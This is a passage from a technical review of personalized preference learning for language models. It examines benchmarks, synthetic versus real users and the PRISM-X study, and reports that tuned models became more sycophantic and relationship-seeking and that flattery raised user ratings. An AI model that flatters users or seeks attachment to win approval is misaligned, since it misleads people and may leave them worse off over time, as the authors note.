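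PReF's win rate on this dataset was about 10 points higher than the pooled model's. With ten answers from a new user, PReF's responses beat unpersonalized ones 80.2% of the time, while responses that followed the instructions participants had written for their ideal chatbot won 61.9% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that PReF has a clear advantage in capturing individual preferences. But GPT-4o simulated these individuals by interpreting profiles, and a real participant might well have preferred the response that followed their own instructions.

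The same problem affects the evidence for PReF's central assumption. Accuracy on the PRISM-based data improved little beyond six base functions, which Shenfeld and colleagues take as a sign of how many are needed. But one language model produced every judgement from similar profiles, so the judgements may vary in only a few ways even if the people behind the profiles differ in many more.

### The study with 28 volunteers

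Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on people who chose by their own taste. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT focused on science and engineering, but their chart of individual results shows only 25. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons to estimate the person's weights, and the other 15 used random prompts to test the estimate. The base functions came from Attributes.

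Each test question paired GPT-4o's default response with a revised one. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o revise the default many times, with different random traits, and used the volunteer's estimated weights to select one revision. Volunteers preferred the selected revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

This is an outcome measure, and a better one than any of the synthetic scores. It shows that base functions learned entirely from role-played users can help produce responses that real people prefer to GPT-4o's default ones. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalization, because the study didn't include a model that was optimized in the same way and selected from the same revisions, but used one set of weights for everyone.

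That comparison matters especially here because real people are unlikely to divide evenly on these traits. Most volunteers presumably preferred polite responses to rude ones, and probably engaging ones to unengaging ones. PReF would learn to avoid rude revisions separately for each person, but a pooled model could learn this once for everyone. The selected response had also been revised one extra time, which might improve it for any reader.

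Some volunteers preferred the selected response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Because of this variation, the confidence interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the 375 comparisons, 15 from each of 25 people, were independent. The variation doesn't establish that the weights were personal, since some people may just like revised responses more than others do. Showing each volunteer some responses selected with another volunteer's weights would test this directly. Eldagla and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for reward models and, on real choices, found no advantage for a person's own weights.

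### How diverse the users must be

Methods such as PReF and LoRe can learn a base function only if some users care about it. Suppose the true rewards have two base functions, humour and detail, but every user in the training data gives them equal weight. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two, so a model can't learn humour and detail separately from this data. This matters only when a new user wants one without the other.

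Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem about learning from a fixed group of users. The measure of success is regret, the reward that users lose when the model recommends something other than their best response. The central condition, decision-relevant user diversity, requires the users' weights to cover every direction in which a mistake about the base functions could change somebody's best response. In simplified form, let g be the difference between a wrong set of base functions and the true one. The average squared effect of the mistake on users' scores is

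E[(λ · g)²] = E[gᵀGg], where G = E[λλᵀ]

If this average stays above some positive minimum for every mistake that would cause regret, the users' choices will eventually reveal the mistake. Kang proves that total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the model is in use. The condition holds, for example, when G has full rank, which means that every direction matters to at least one user.

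Kang also presents the diversity condition as necessary, with a proof that without it regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. This half of the result is doubtful. Both halves assume that every user's best response is clearly better than the runner-up and that the set of candidate models is compact, which roughly means that it contains its limiting cases. Another of Kang's theorems uses only these two assumptions to show that any model with positive regret fits the data worse than the truth by at least a fixed amount. If diversity failed, some models with positive regret would fit almost as well as the truth, which would contradict that theorem. The two assumptions therefore seem to guarantee diversity by themselves, which would leave no cases for the lower bound to cover.

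The full-rank test is still a useful way to compare populations. Kang doesn't discuss PersonalLLM, but G is easy to calculate for weights from a Dirichlet distribution over ten reward models. Its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the population covers each direction, are 1/10 for the direction in which all ten weights are equal and

1 / (10(1 + 10α))

for the other nine. These are positive for every value of α, so random weights supply the diversity by construction. At α = 0.001 the nine eigenvalues are 0.099, nearly the same as the first, and at α = 0.1 they are 0.05. With 1,000 users at the lower setting, each reward model has about 100 users who nearly copy it. The Attributes users are perfectly balanced, if one assumes that GPT-4o simply added up their two traits: all seven eigenvalues are 2/7.

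Real people's preferences may not be balanced this way. If people mostly want the same qualities and differ only slightly, G has one large eigenvalue and the rest are close to zero. G may still have full rank, but a method would need far more data to learn the base functions that distinguish one person from another. This would fit Eldagla and colleagues' finding that, in PRISM and Community Alignment, a direction shared by everyone accounted for all of the model's predictive gain.

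Kang's theorem does not cover new users because it assumes a fixed group. The training choices determine a new person's reward only if that person's weights are a combination of the training users' weights. In PersonalLLM, this condition is almost certain to hold once the training set includes followers of all ten reward models, because every new user is another mixture of the same ten. But a real new user may care about something for which PReF has no base function. PAL has a similar limitation because it cannot represent people outside the range of its prototypes.

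## The same methods on choices made by real people

In tests on synthetic users, VPL beat a pooled model by 25 points on UF-P-2, and PAL beat one by 33 points on the summaries relabelled by length. On PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark of real people's choices, both scored below the pooled model, although they had far less training data. Other personalized models have beaten a pooled model on real choices by about 2 to 9 points.

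### How PersonalRewardBench selects people and pairs

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built the benchmark from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask two unnamed language models a question and pick the better response. The release Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues list Chatbot Arena among the collections without stable identifiers, so the user count may treat several people as one user or count the same person more than once.

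PRISM participants had rated up to four responses at a time. Ryan and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs and dropped any pair whose ratings differed by less than 10% of the scale. Three filters then reduced both datasets:

| Pairs kept | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| From users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| If GPT-4o-mini also judged that reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
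| If five language models also failed to agree on the better response | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The paper is inconsistent about the number of users. The abstract gives 854, while the introduction gives 131 from Chatbot Arena and 720 from PRISM, which makes 851. But the training, validation and test groups together contain 723 PRISM users, which would bring the total to 854, so the abstract is probably right.

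Half of the users, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM, are for testing. A model can learn about each test user from the earliest 70% of their data and must predict their choices in the rest. The median Chatbot Arena user supplied seven pairs, so the model typically has about five choices to learn from and two to predict. The median PRISM user supplied 22 pairs, but from only five conversations.

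The filters make the benchmark harder, but they don't guarantee that people disagree about the remaining pairs. When Poddar and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback, they had every simulated user's choice on every pair, so they could keep exactly the disputed ones. Ryan and colleagues usually had only one person's choice on each pair, so they used disagreement among five language models instead. Those models may disagree because tastes differ or because the two responses are about equally good. A person's choice between two equally good responses can be close to arbitrary, so the last filter probably raises the share of unpredictable choices as well as disputed ones.

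The filter also puts Llama 3.3 70B at a disadvantage. It was one of the five filtering models, and Ryan and colleagues also tested it as a judge without information about the user. Its accuracy of 54% to 57% is low partly because the filter had removed every pair on which all five models agreed. The benchmark also represents a small part of ordinary use, since only 4% of the Chatbot Arena conversations remained.

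### VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe against the pooled model

Ryan and colleagues propose SynthesizeMe, a method that describes each user in words. A language model generates a possible explanation for why the user preferred one response in each earlier pair. The method keeps explanations that came with a correct prediction and that help predict the user's other choices. The model writes a short persona from these explanations, and the method adds a few of the user's choices as examples. The resulting prompt can go to a language model judge or into a reward model's training data.

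These are the results for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without user information | 53.70% ± 4.05 | 52.80% ± 1.24 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.62% ± 3.96 | 55.24% ± 1.25 |
| VPL | 54.93% ± 5.71 | 58.23% ± 1.75 |
| PAL | 56.69% ± 5.81 | 54.23% ± 1.73 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.31% ± 5.46 | 64.29% ± 1.73 |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.72% ± 5.28 | 62.74% ± 1.73 |

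SynthesizeMe made the judge more accurate, but the pooled reward model, which had no information about the user, was still more accurate. Adding SynthesizeMe to the reward model had little effect, ranging from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.4 across three model sizes and two datasets. The reward models' Chatbot Arena percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 284 pairs, so the largest gain amounts to four pairs. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that these gains fall within the confidence intervals and recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges.

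The low scores of VPL and PAL are harder to interpret because the pooled model had much more training data. It learned from the unfiltered datasets, with 23,025 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. VPL and PAL need earlier choices from each user, and they apparently had only the filtered data. The 23 Chatbot Arena users in the training group would have supplied about 235 pairs, or about a hundredth of what the pooled model had. For PRISM, the fraction is about a seventh.

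PAL had a further handicap because Ryan and colleagues gave it two prototypes to describe hundreds of real people. That number suited the length-relabelled summaries, which had two groups.

VPL and PAL scored 6 to 13 points below the pooled model, probably mainly because of unequal training. With the pooled model's data, a personalized model should have roughly matched the pooled model even if it learned nothing about individuals. The benchmark shows that thousands of other people's choices are more useful than a handful of the user's own, but it doesn't show how much VPL or PAL would add to a pooled model trained on the same data.

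Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas fit the people they describe. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched that statement. With Llama 70B, 56% of personas matched their own user's statement, while 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen user's. The personas contain some information about the individual, but much of their content would suit almost anyone.

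### A personalized model that beats the pooled one

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success on the same benchmark. P-GenRM is a language model that reads some of a user's earlier choices and the current question. It describes what the user probably wants in this situation, turns the description into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. The description can change from question to question, whereas a user's VPL vector or PAL weights stay the same.

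Zhang, Lin and colleagues first trained the model on evaluations that OpenAI's o3 wrote, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. In the strongest version, P-GenRM averages 16 scores based on the user's own history and combines them with eight based on the histories of similar users. The figures after the ± sign are standard errors over five runs, so they are not directly comparable with the wider 95% intervals above.

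| Model (Llama 3.1 8B) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.21% ± 2.07 | 63.27% ± 0.62 |
| P-GenRM, one score | 72.68% ± 1.85 | 65.32% ± 0.56 |
| P-GenRM, 24 scores | 75.92% ± 1.70 | 68.06% ± 0.69 |

The strongest version leads the pooled model by 8.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 4.8 on PRISM, both several times the standard error of the difference. With one score per response, the leads are 5.5 and 2.1 points, about two standard errors or slightly more. In the same experiments, VPL and PAL again scored between 56% and 59%.

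It is less clear how much of this lead comes from personalization, because P-GenRM not only has access to the user's history but also reasons in words before scoring and was trained in several stages. Without the reinforcement learning and a final stage on difficult examples, its accuracy on PRISM was only 57.08%, well below the pooled model's. In those stages, it could have learned what PRISM participants like in general as well as how to use an individual's history.

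When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used only the eight scores from similar users, accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points, to 66.90% on Chatbot Arena and 57.65% on PRISM, so P-GenRM does use the person's own history. But the wrong person's history can mislead a model, so the drop overstates what the right history adds. Measuring that requires a comparison with P-GenRM trained the same way without any history.

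Zhang, Lin and colleagues came closer to that control in a smaller experiment, which used o3 to predict choices in a 15% sample of PRISM and varied only the information about the user. Accuracy was 62.42% with no information about the user, 64.02% when o3 first inferred a persona, and 64.24% with participants' own instructions for how a model should behave. Combining the persona, these instructions and the participants' ratings of what mattered to them gave 66.17%. This suggests a real gain of 2 to 4 points, though the paper gives no margin of error for it.

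Bai and colleagues reported a lead of almost 8 points for PAT on Pick-a-Pic. This result isolates the effect of personal weights better, but it concerns images, and repeated images may have inflated it.

### Disagreement and the size of the gain

Dong and colleagues compared eight approaches on three datasets, starting from the same base model, Llama 2 7B, for most of them. They included a pooled model, a separate reward model for each user, VPL, and a personalized reward model with the same design as P-DPO, the method of Li and colleagues. The other four were:

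- an existing reward model without further training
- a model that received the user's identifier in the prompt
- a language model that received three similar choices by the same user
- Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a small network to predict preferences from a few examples

Only Reddit TL;DR contains real choices, made by five workers. P-SOUPS is synthetic and has six users with opposed preferences. In the third dataset, which comes from PersonalLLM, each of eight users copies one reward model. The table shows accuracy with the largest training set for each dataset:

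| Dataset | Choices | Disagreement rate | Pooled | VPL | Personalized reward model | Its lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Synthetic | 100% | 49% | 62% | 86% | 37 |
| PersonalLLM | Synthetic | 87% | 74% | 74% | 88% | 14 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real | 49% | 64% | 64% | 68% | 4 |

The lead shrinks as disagreement falls, as the accuracy-gap formula predicts. Dong and colleagues conclude that the room for personalization in a dataset predicts the gain. But three datasets are little evidence for a general relationship, and these also differ in subject, number of users and consistency.

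The disagreement rate alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because it counts a pair as disputed if even one user dissents. At least 30% of the workers dissented from the majority on 27% of the Reddit pairs, while at least 30% of the users did so on 16% of the PersonalLLM pairs. By this stricter count, Reddit has more disagreement, yet its gain is smaller. One reason PersonalLLM gains more is that its users are perfectly consistent. Another is that one of them is an outlier who agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. With a smaller training set, the pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, the personalized model 57% and a separate reward model 71%.

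VPL may have a different problem, because its published accuracy on PersonalLLM matches the pooled model's to two decimal places for each of the eight users. Posterior collapse, which Kim and Kim found in VPL with newer models, would produce this match, but a copying error in the table could too.

The personalized reward model's 4-point lead over the pooled model on Reddit is one of the few gains on real choices where both models had the same data. But it covers only the five busiest workers, and Dong and colleagues report no margin of error. With 1,000 training choices instead of 35,000, the personalized model was 2 points behind.

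### Losses in safety and reasoning

In their abstract, Dong and colleagues warn that personalization can reduce safety by up to 20%. To measure side effects, they further trained an existing reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Before this training, the model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning.

| Further training on | Safety, separate models | Safety, pooled model | Reasoning, separate models | Reasoning, pooled model |
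|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 82% | 70% | 77% | 58% |
| PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 93% | 87% | 84% | 83% |

The pooled model lost more than the separate personal models in every case, so personalization can't be the main cause of the losses, which Dong and colleagues call a "personalization tax". Further training on the synthetic choices is a better explanation. In P-SOUPS, users contradict one another on every pair, so a pooled model has nothing consistent to learn, and the training may damage what it had learned before. On Reddit, the only dataset of real choices, the separate models lost nothing but gained almost nothing. These results are therefore little help in predicting what a model would lose if it were personalized for real users.

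### Personalized RewardBench and its written criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with a similar name, tries to separate personal fit from general quality. It uses 2,830 questions from an existing dataset, LaMP-QA, each asked by a different user. Every question comes with criteria for a response that would satisfy the person who asked it, based on needs that person had stated. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the criteria and one designed to avoid them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first response higher.

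Ma and colleagues divided the questions among five annotators, who rated the responses from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and the personal criteria. Gemini rewrote responses that an annotator had criticized. On the personal criteria, the preferred responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49.

Ma and colleagues' ratings don't quite support their claim that the two responses have equivalent general quality and differ only in personal fit. Preferred responses averaged 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than rejected ones on helpfulness, depending on the subject, and were also rated more accurate and more relevant in all three subject areas. These differences are much smaller than the difference in personal fit, but a reward model could use them to choose correctly without any information about the user.

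The best scores suggest that models do this to some extent. Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, with 72.36% on arts and entertainment, 75.94% on lifestyle and 75.51% on society. Ma and colleagues say this is because personal criteria partly overlap with what people generally consider helpful. When they gave Gemini the criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are clear once the model has the criteria.

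They retested VPL, PAL, SynthesizeMe and a pooled model, training all four on choices from Chatbot Arena. VPL and PAL were designed to learn from a user's choices, but the benchmark has only one question per user and no earlier choices, so they had to work from text about the user instead. With Llama 3.1 8B and user profiles, VPL scored 70.52% on lifestyle and the pooled model scored 60.26%. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, VPL scored 57.39% and the pooled model scored 68.55%. Because the ranking changes with the base model, these results are weak evidence for either VPL or the pooled model.

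The validated pairs do not record users' own choices, because the people who asked the questions never saw the responses. The annotators confirmed that a response met a list of criteria, much as the crowdworkers in *Personalized Soups* judged by assigned preferences. Criteria drawn from a real person's stated needs are more realistic than a preference for unfriendly responses, but that person might still have preferred the rejected response, perhaps because it was clearer or raised something they hadn't thought of. People are also not very good at judging how well a response fits someone else. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among trained annotators who rated personalized responses, and concludes that users should ideally judge the responses themselves.

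Ma and colleagues also argue that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. They used six reward models to select or train another model's responses, and ranked the six by the quality of the results. The rank correlation with benchmark scores was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, higher than for PersonalRewardBench. With only six models, however, a correlation must be close to 0.9 to make chance an unlikely explanation. The language model that judged the final responses used the same written criteria as the benchmark, which gives the benchmark an advantage in predicting the result, for the same reason that synthetic users built to fit a method favor that method.

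### Why the gains are smaller on real choices

The following table compares VPL's and PAL's results on synthetic users with their results on real choices. The PersonalRewardBench rows are for Llama 3.1 8B in the experiments by Ryan and colleagues.

| Method | Test | Choices | Pooled comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | UF-P-2 | Synthetic | Same data | +24.9 |
| VPL | UF-P-4 | Synthetic | Same data | +8.0 |
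| VPL | Reddit TL;DR | Real | Same data | 0 |
| VPL | PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | Real | Far more data | −13.4 |
| VPL | PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | Real | Far more data | −6.1 |
| PAL | Reddit TL;DR, relabelled by length | Synthetic | One prototype instead of two | +32.9 |
| PAL | Reddit TL;DR, original choices | Real | One prototype instead of five | +0.4 |
| PAL | PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena | Real | Far more data | −11.6 |
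| PAL | PersonalRewardBench, PRISM | Real | Far more data | −10.1 |

All of these figures are differences in the share of choices predicted correctly, but the test pairs, base models and pooled baselines vary. The negative figures mostly reflect unequal training data. The Reddit comparisons are fairer because the pooled and personalized models learned from the same choices. The gains of 25 and 33 points shrink to almost nothing in those comparisons.

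Low disagreement explains part of this. On Reddit, even if the workers were perfectly consistent, a perfect personalized model could beat the majority vote by only 13 to 19 points, so no method could gain 25 points on such data. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent, and at 90% the model could gain only 3 to 9 points. But the personalized reward model gained 4 points on Reddit and VPL gained none, so VPL missed differences that another method could learn.

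PRISM seems to leave more room for improving on a pooled model. *PEBS* (2026) trained a pooled model on PRISM without the filters that use language models and predicted 64.00% of choices by unseen users. This is almost the same as in the experiments on the filtered data, so the filters are probably not the main reason PRISM choices are hard to predict. If people flip about 12% of their choices, a rough estimate from the PRISM-X ratings, a perfect model of each person would reach 88%. The 24-point gap could come partly from individual taste and partly from qualities that everyone values but the pooled model fails to recognize. In *PEBS*, increasing the model's size from half a billion to 7 billion parameters added about 3 points, which suggests that some of the gap comes from shared qualities. However, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added nothing in the experiments by Ryan and colleagues.

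Noisy choices also reduce the gain, but not enough to explain the results on their own. In the accuracy-gap formula, flipping a share e of choices multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e. A gain of 25 points would fall to 19 with 12% of choices flipped, and to 12.5 with 25% flipped. Noise reduces the gain further by making it harder to infer a user's preferences from their earlier choices, especially if there are few of them.

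The number of choices per person matters too. On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe's accuracy as a judge rose by about 0.8 points with each additional choice by the user. Accuracy on PRISM did not rise in the same way, perhaps because extra pairs there usually come from the same conversation and reveal little new. Researchers who rely on the published PRISM dataset can't collect more data. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests a reward model designed to adapt to individuals, the participants with enough data averaged six conversations each.

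But a shortage of comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from the personal part of their model even for people with at least 250.

That finding is easier to explain if the models describe people in the wrong way, for example by applying one fixed summary of a person to every question. P-GenRM, which generates new criteria for each question, did better on PRISM than VPL, PAL or the pooled model. PAT's gain on Pick-a-Pic also suggests that a few prototypes may describe people too coarsely.

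Neither result proves that structure is the problem, since other causes may partly explain both leads. For Reddit, low disagreement is the best-supported explanation. For PRISM, a poor description of how people differ seems more likely than a lack of differences, because P-GenRM and o3 both predicted choices better when given information about the person.

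## PRISM-X: real participants and their simulated copies

Personalizing a language model involves writing responses that a person prefers, as well as predicting which response the person will choose. Kirk, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could write such responses in PRISM-X. They trained a P-DPO model on the choices that PRISM participants had made in 2023, and in September 2025 they invited the same people back to talk to it. They also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, so each simulated user can be compared with the person it imitates.

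### Four models in a blind comparison

Of the 1,500 original participants, 530 returned. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose model, without further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model after ordinary DPO training on everyone's PRISM choices.
- The individual model was the same Llama model after P-DPO training on the same choices, with ten learned vectors for each participant.
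- The prompted model had no further training but received a description of the participant in its prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues randomly varied its size (8 or 70 billion parameters) and the description (demographic details, with or without a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's PRISM data).

The experiment had four rounds. Three covered the same kinds of subject as PRISM, and the fourth covered the participant's emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not. In each round, participants wrote one opening prompt, saw a response from every model and picked the one they liked most. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, although nobody actually paid.

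### The pooled model as the decisive control

Unlike the base model, the individual model has learned both what PRISM participants in general like and something about the person it is talking to. The pooled model has learned only the general preferences. The difference between the individual and pooled models is therefore the best estimate of what personalization adds, while comparing the individual model with the base model mixes the two effects.

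| Model | Share of first-response choices | Rating compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The individual model gained 5.78 points on a 100-point scale, but the pooled model achieved three quarters of that gain with no information about who was talking to it. Without the pooled model for comparison, the full gain would have looked like a clear success for personalization. The individual model beat the pooled model by 1.46 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8. The experiment was large enough to show that a big average benefit from personalization with this P-DPO model is very unlikely.

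Based on the participants' rankings, a person would rank the individual model above the pooled one about 51% of the time. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o role-play PRISM participants, the figure was 62% to 66%, though it was inflated because ties counted as wins.

### How certain the individual gain is

The next table shows the individual model's advantage over the pooled model on each measure. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The last column shows the p-value adjusted for the number of comparisons in the same analysis.

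| Measure | Individual model's advantage | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response, liked most | 12% higher odds | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| First response, most personalized | 7% higher odds | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Ranked first, preference | 6% higher odds | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Ranked first, personalization | 9% higher odds | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| Full ranking, preference | 7% higher odds | 0.075 | 0.075 |
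| Full ranking, personalization | 8% higher odds | 0.060 | 0.072 |
| Rating, preference | 1.46 points | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Rating, how engaging | 1.77 points | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Rating, personalization | 1.45 points | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Willingness to pay | $0.10 a week | 0.043 | 0.052 |

The individual model did better on all ten measures, but only the three ratings have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 after adjustment. The adjustment is mild because the analyses include comparisons with the prompted model that had clear outcomes. If the same kind of adjustment were applied to these ten comparisons alone, every p-value would be about 0.09 or higher.

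Technical failures make the rating advantage less certain still. In about 6.7% of conversations, participants saw an error message in place of a response, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. It also raised the ratings of the other models in that round by about 1.7 points, presumably because they looked good by comparison. Kirk, Liu and colleagues adjusted for errors statistically in their main analysis and checked the result in several other ways:

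| Treatment of errors | Individual, compared with base | Pooled, compared with base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +6.30 | +2.26 | 4.04 |
| Statistical adjustment (main analysis) | +5.78 | +4.33 | 1.46 |
| Remove conversations with errors | +6.23 | +5.33 | 0.90 |
| Remove whole rounds with errors | +6.23 | +5.55 | 0.68 |
| Remove participants who saw any error | +6.20 | +5.79 | 0.41 |

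Both tuned models beat the base model in every row, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues emphasize. But the individual model's lead over the pooled one shrinks as the analysis removes more of the data that errors could have affected. Judging by the published margins of error, the last three differences are too small to distinguish from zero. The individual model's lead is steadier in the choice of first response, where its odds are still about 12% higher after removing rounds with errors. A small advantage in first responses is plausible, but the evidence that it lasts through a conversation is weak.

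Even a clear difference would not have come entirely from knowledge of the individual. P-DPO also changes the training objective and puts extra vectors in front of the prompt, and either change might affect response quality for everyone. Giving participants the same P-DPO model with the generic vectors, or with another participant's, would show whether it matters whose vectors the model uses.

### Possible reasons for the small gain

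PRISM-X tested one method under fairly difficult conditions. Each participant had supplied only about five conversations, the language model was small, and the test came almost two years after the training choices.

The delay is probably the least serious of these problems. Kirk, Liu and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Their taste in responses may have changed more than their stated principles, though, because the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and experienced users may judge responses differently.

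The pooled model may also have picked up clues about users from their prompts. Kirk, Liu and colleagues suggest that this would work especially well if participants returned to the same topics and wrote in the same style as two years earlier.

An average can also hide larger benefits for a few people. If one participant in seven preferred the individual model by ten points and everyone else was indifferent, the average difference would be about 1.4 points. People with unusual tastes would be most likely to benefit.

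### Response length and sycophancy

First responses from the two tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a first response by 1.57. Length explains much of the prompted model's poor result, so the experiment is weak evidence against prompting, especially against prompting larger and better models.

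After adjusting for length, Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that the individual model kept a significant lead over the base model, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. They conclude that individual tuning has benefits beyond producing longer text. But if the two tuned models wrote equally long responses, as the single average suggests, length raised their odds equally. An extra 49 characters would multiply the odds of choosing either by about 1.25. Dividing by this factor reduces the individual model's odds from 1.46 times the base model's to 1.17 times, and the pooled model's from 1.31 times to 1.05 times. The pooled model loses most of its lead because its lead was smaller to begin with, and the gap between the two tuned models stays about the same.

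Tuning also changed how the models treated people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy (flattery and unwarranted agreement) and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking (acting more like a friend than a tool). With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a preference rating 2.25 points higher. The increase in sycophancy could therefore account for about one rating point, nearly as much as the entire difference between the individual and pooled models.

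This is only a correlation, and participants rewarded specific, concrete responses even more. But it shows a limit of using preference ratings to measure outcomes, even when the ratings come from the right people, because someone may enjoy a flattering response today and be worse off after months of them.

### GPT-4o copies of the participants

For the simulated experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, self-description and stated wishes for AI behaviour. They made two main kinds of copy. A judging copy read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. A conversing copy received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them.

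In aggregate, the copies' rankings resembled the human ones. Kirk, Liu and colleagues used each set of rankings to estimate how likely each model was to come first. The estimates from the human rankings correlated at 0.99 with those from the judging copies and at 0.98 with those from the conversing copies. The conversing copies also put the models in the same order as the humans did, but the judging copies put the pooled model ahead of the individual one.

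The correlation can be 0.99 despite that mistake because it is based on only four numbers, two of which are nearly equal. The human estimates were 31% for the individual model, 30% for the pooled model, 22% for the base model and 17% for the prompted model. If a simulation matched these numbers exactly except for swapping the top two, the correlation would still be 0.99. The high correlations confirm that the copies could distinguish tuned models from untuned ones, but these correlations are almost useless for judging whether personalization works.

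Kirk, Liu and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between a copy and its participant. Four models form six pairs, and two rankings either agree or disagree about the order of each pair. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by six, so it runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. A copy that swaps the participant's top two models but matches the rest of the ranking has five agreements and one disagreement, for a tau of 0.67.

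| Compared with the participant's ranking | Mean tau | Pairs in agreement, approximately | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Judging copy | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Conversing copy | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The first row measures human self-consistency, which Kirk, Liu and colleagues use as a ceiling because it would be unfair to expect perfect agreement from a copy. A copy could still exceed this ceiling, because ratings and rankings both contain errors, and a copy that reproduced someone's true preferences could match their ranking better than their own ratings do. This hardly matters here, since the copies fell far short of 0.57.

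A fixed ranking is harder to beat than a random one. Based on the participants' pairwise results, predicting the same order for everybody (individual, pooled, base, prompted) would get about 59% of pairs right, a tau of about 0.18. The conversing copies did worse than this, even though each had a profile of the person it was playing. The judging copies did slightly better, and they identified the favourite in 40% of cases, compared with about 31% for the fixed ranking. But they had also read the participant's side of the conversations, which may reveal how satisfied the person was with each model.

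Position bias helps explain how the copies could get the average right and individuals wrong. The conversing copies ranked the model in first position best in 44.9% of rounds and the model in last position best in 7.2%. For the judging copies, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People were much closer to the expected 25%, at 24.1% and 28.6%. Because Kirk, Liu and colleagues randomized the positions, this bias cancels out over many participants, but it still distorts each copy's ranking.

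The copies also tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK and recent news missing from GPT-4o's training data. People's conversations differed much more from one another than the copies' did, especially those about emotional wellbeing. This makes the copies poorly suited to testing personalization, which depends on differences between people.

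The conversing copies were also more sycophantic towards the model than people were (averaging 3.41 against 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 10) and sounded less natural (2.27 against 7.28, also out of 10). They often repeated details from their profiles word for word. When a person became more flattering, the model tended to be more flattering in its next response, but when a copy did so, the model tended to become less flattering, so a study that used only simulated users would have got the direction of this effect wrong.

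### Role-played copies and matched users

GPT-4o makes each copy's choices by interpreting a written profile, whereas P-DPO represents each person by a weighted combination of shared vectors. The copies are therefore not synthetic users matched to the method. Nothing in how they choose favors P-DPO, and the copies that acted as judges preferred the pooled model. So PRISM-X tests role-played simulation in general and provides only indirect evidence about matched users.

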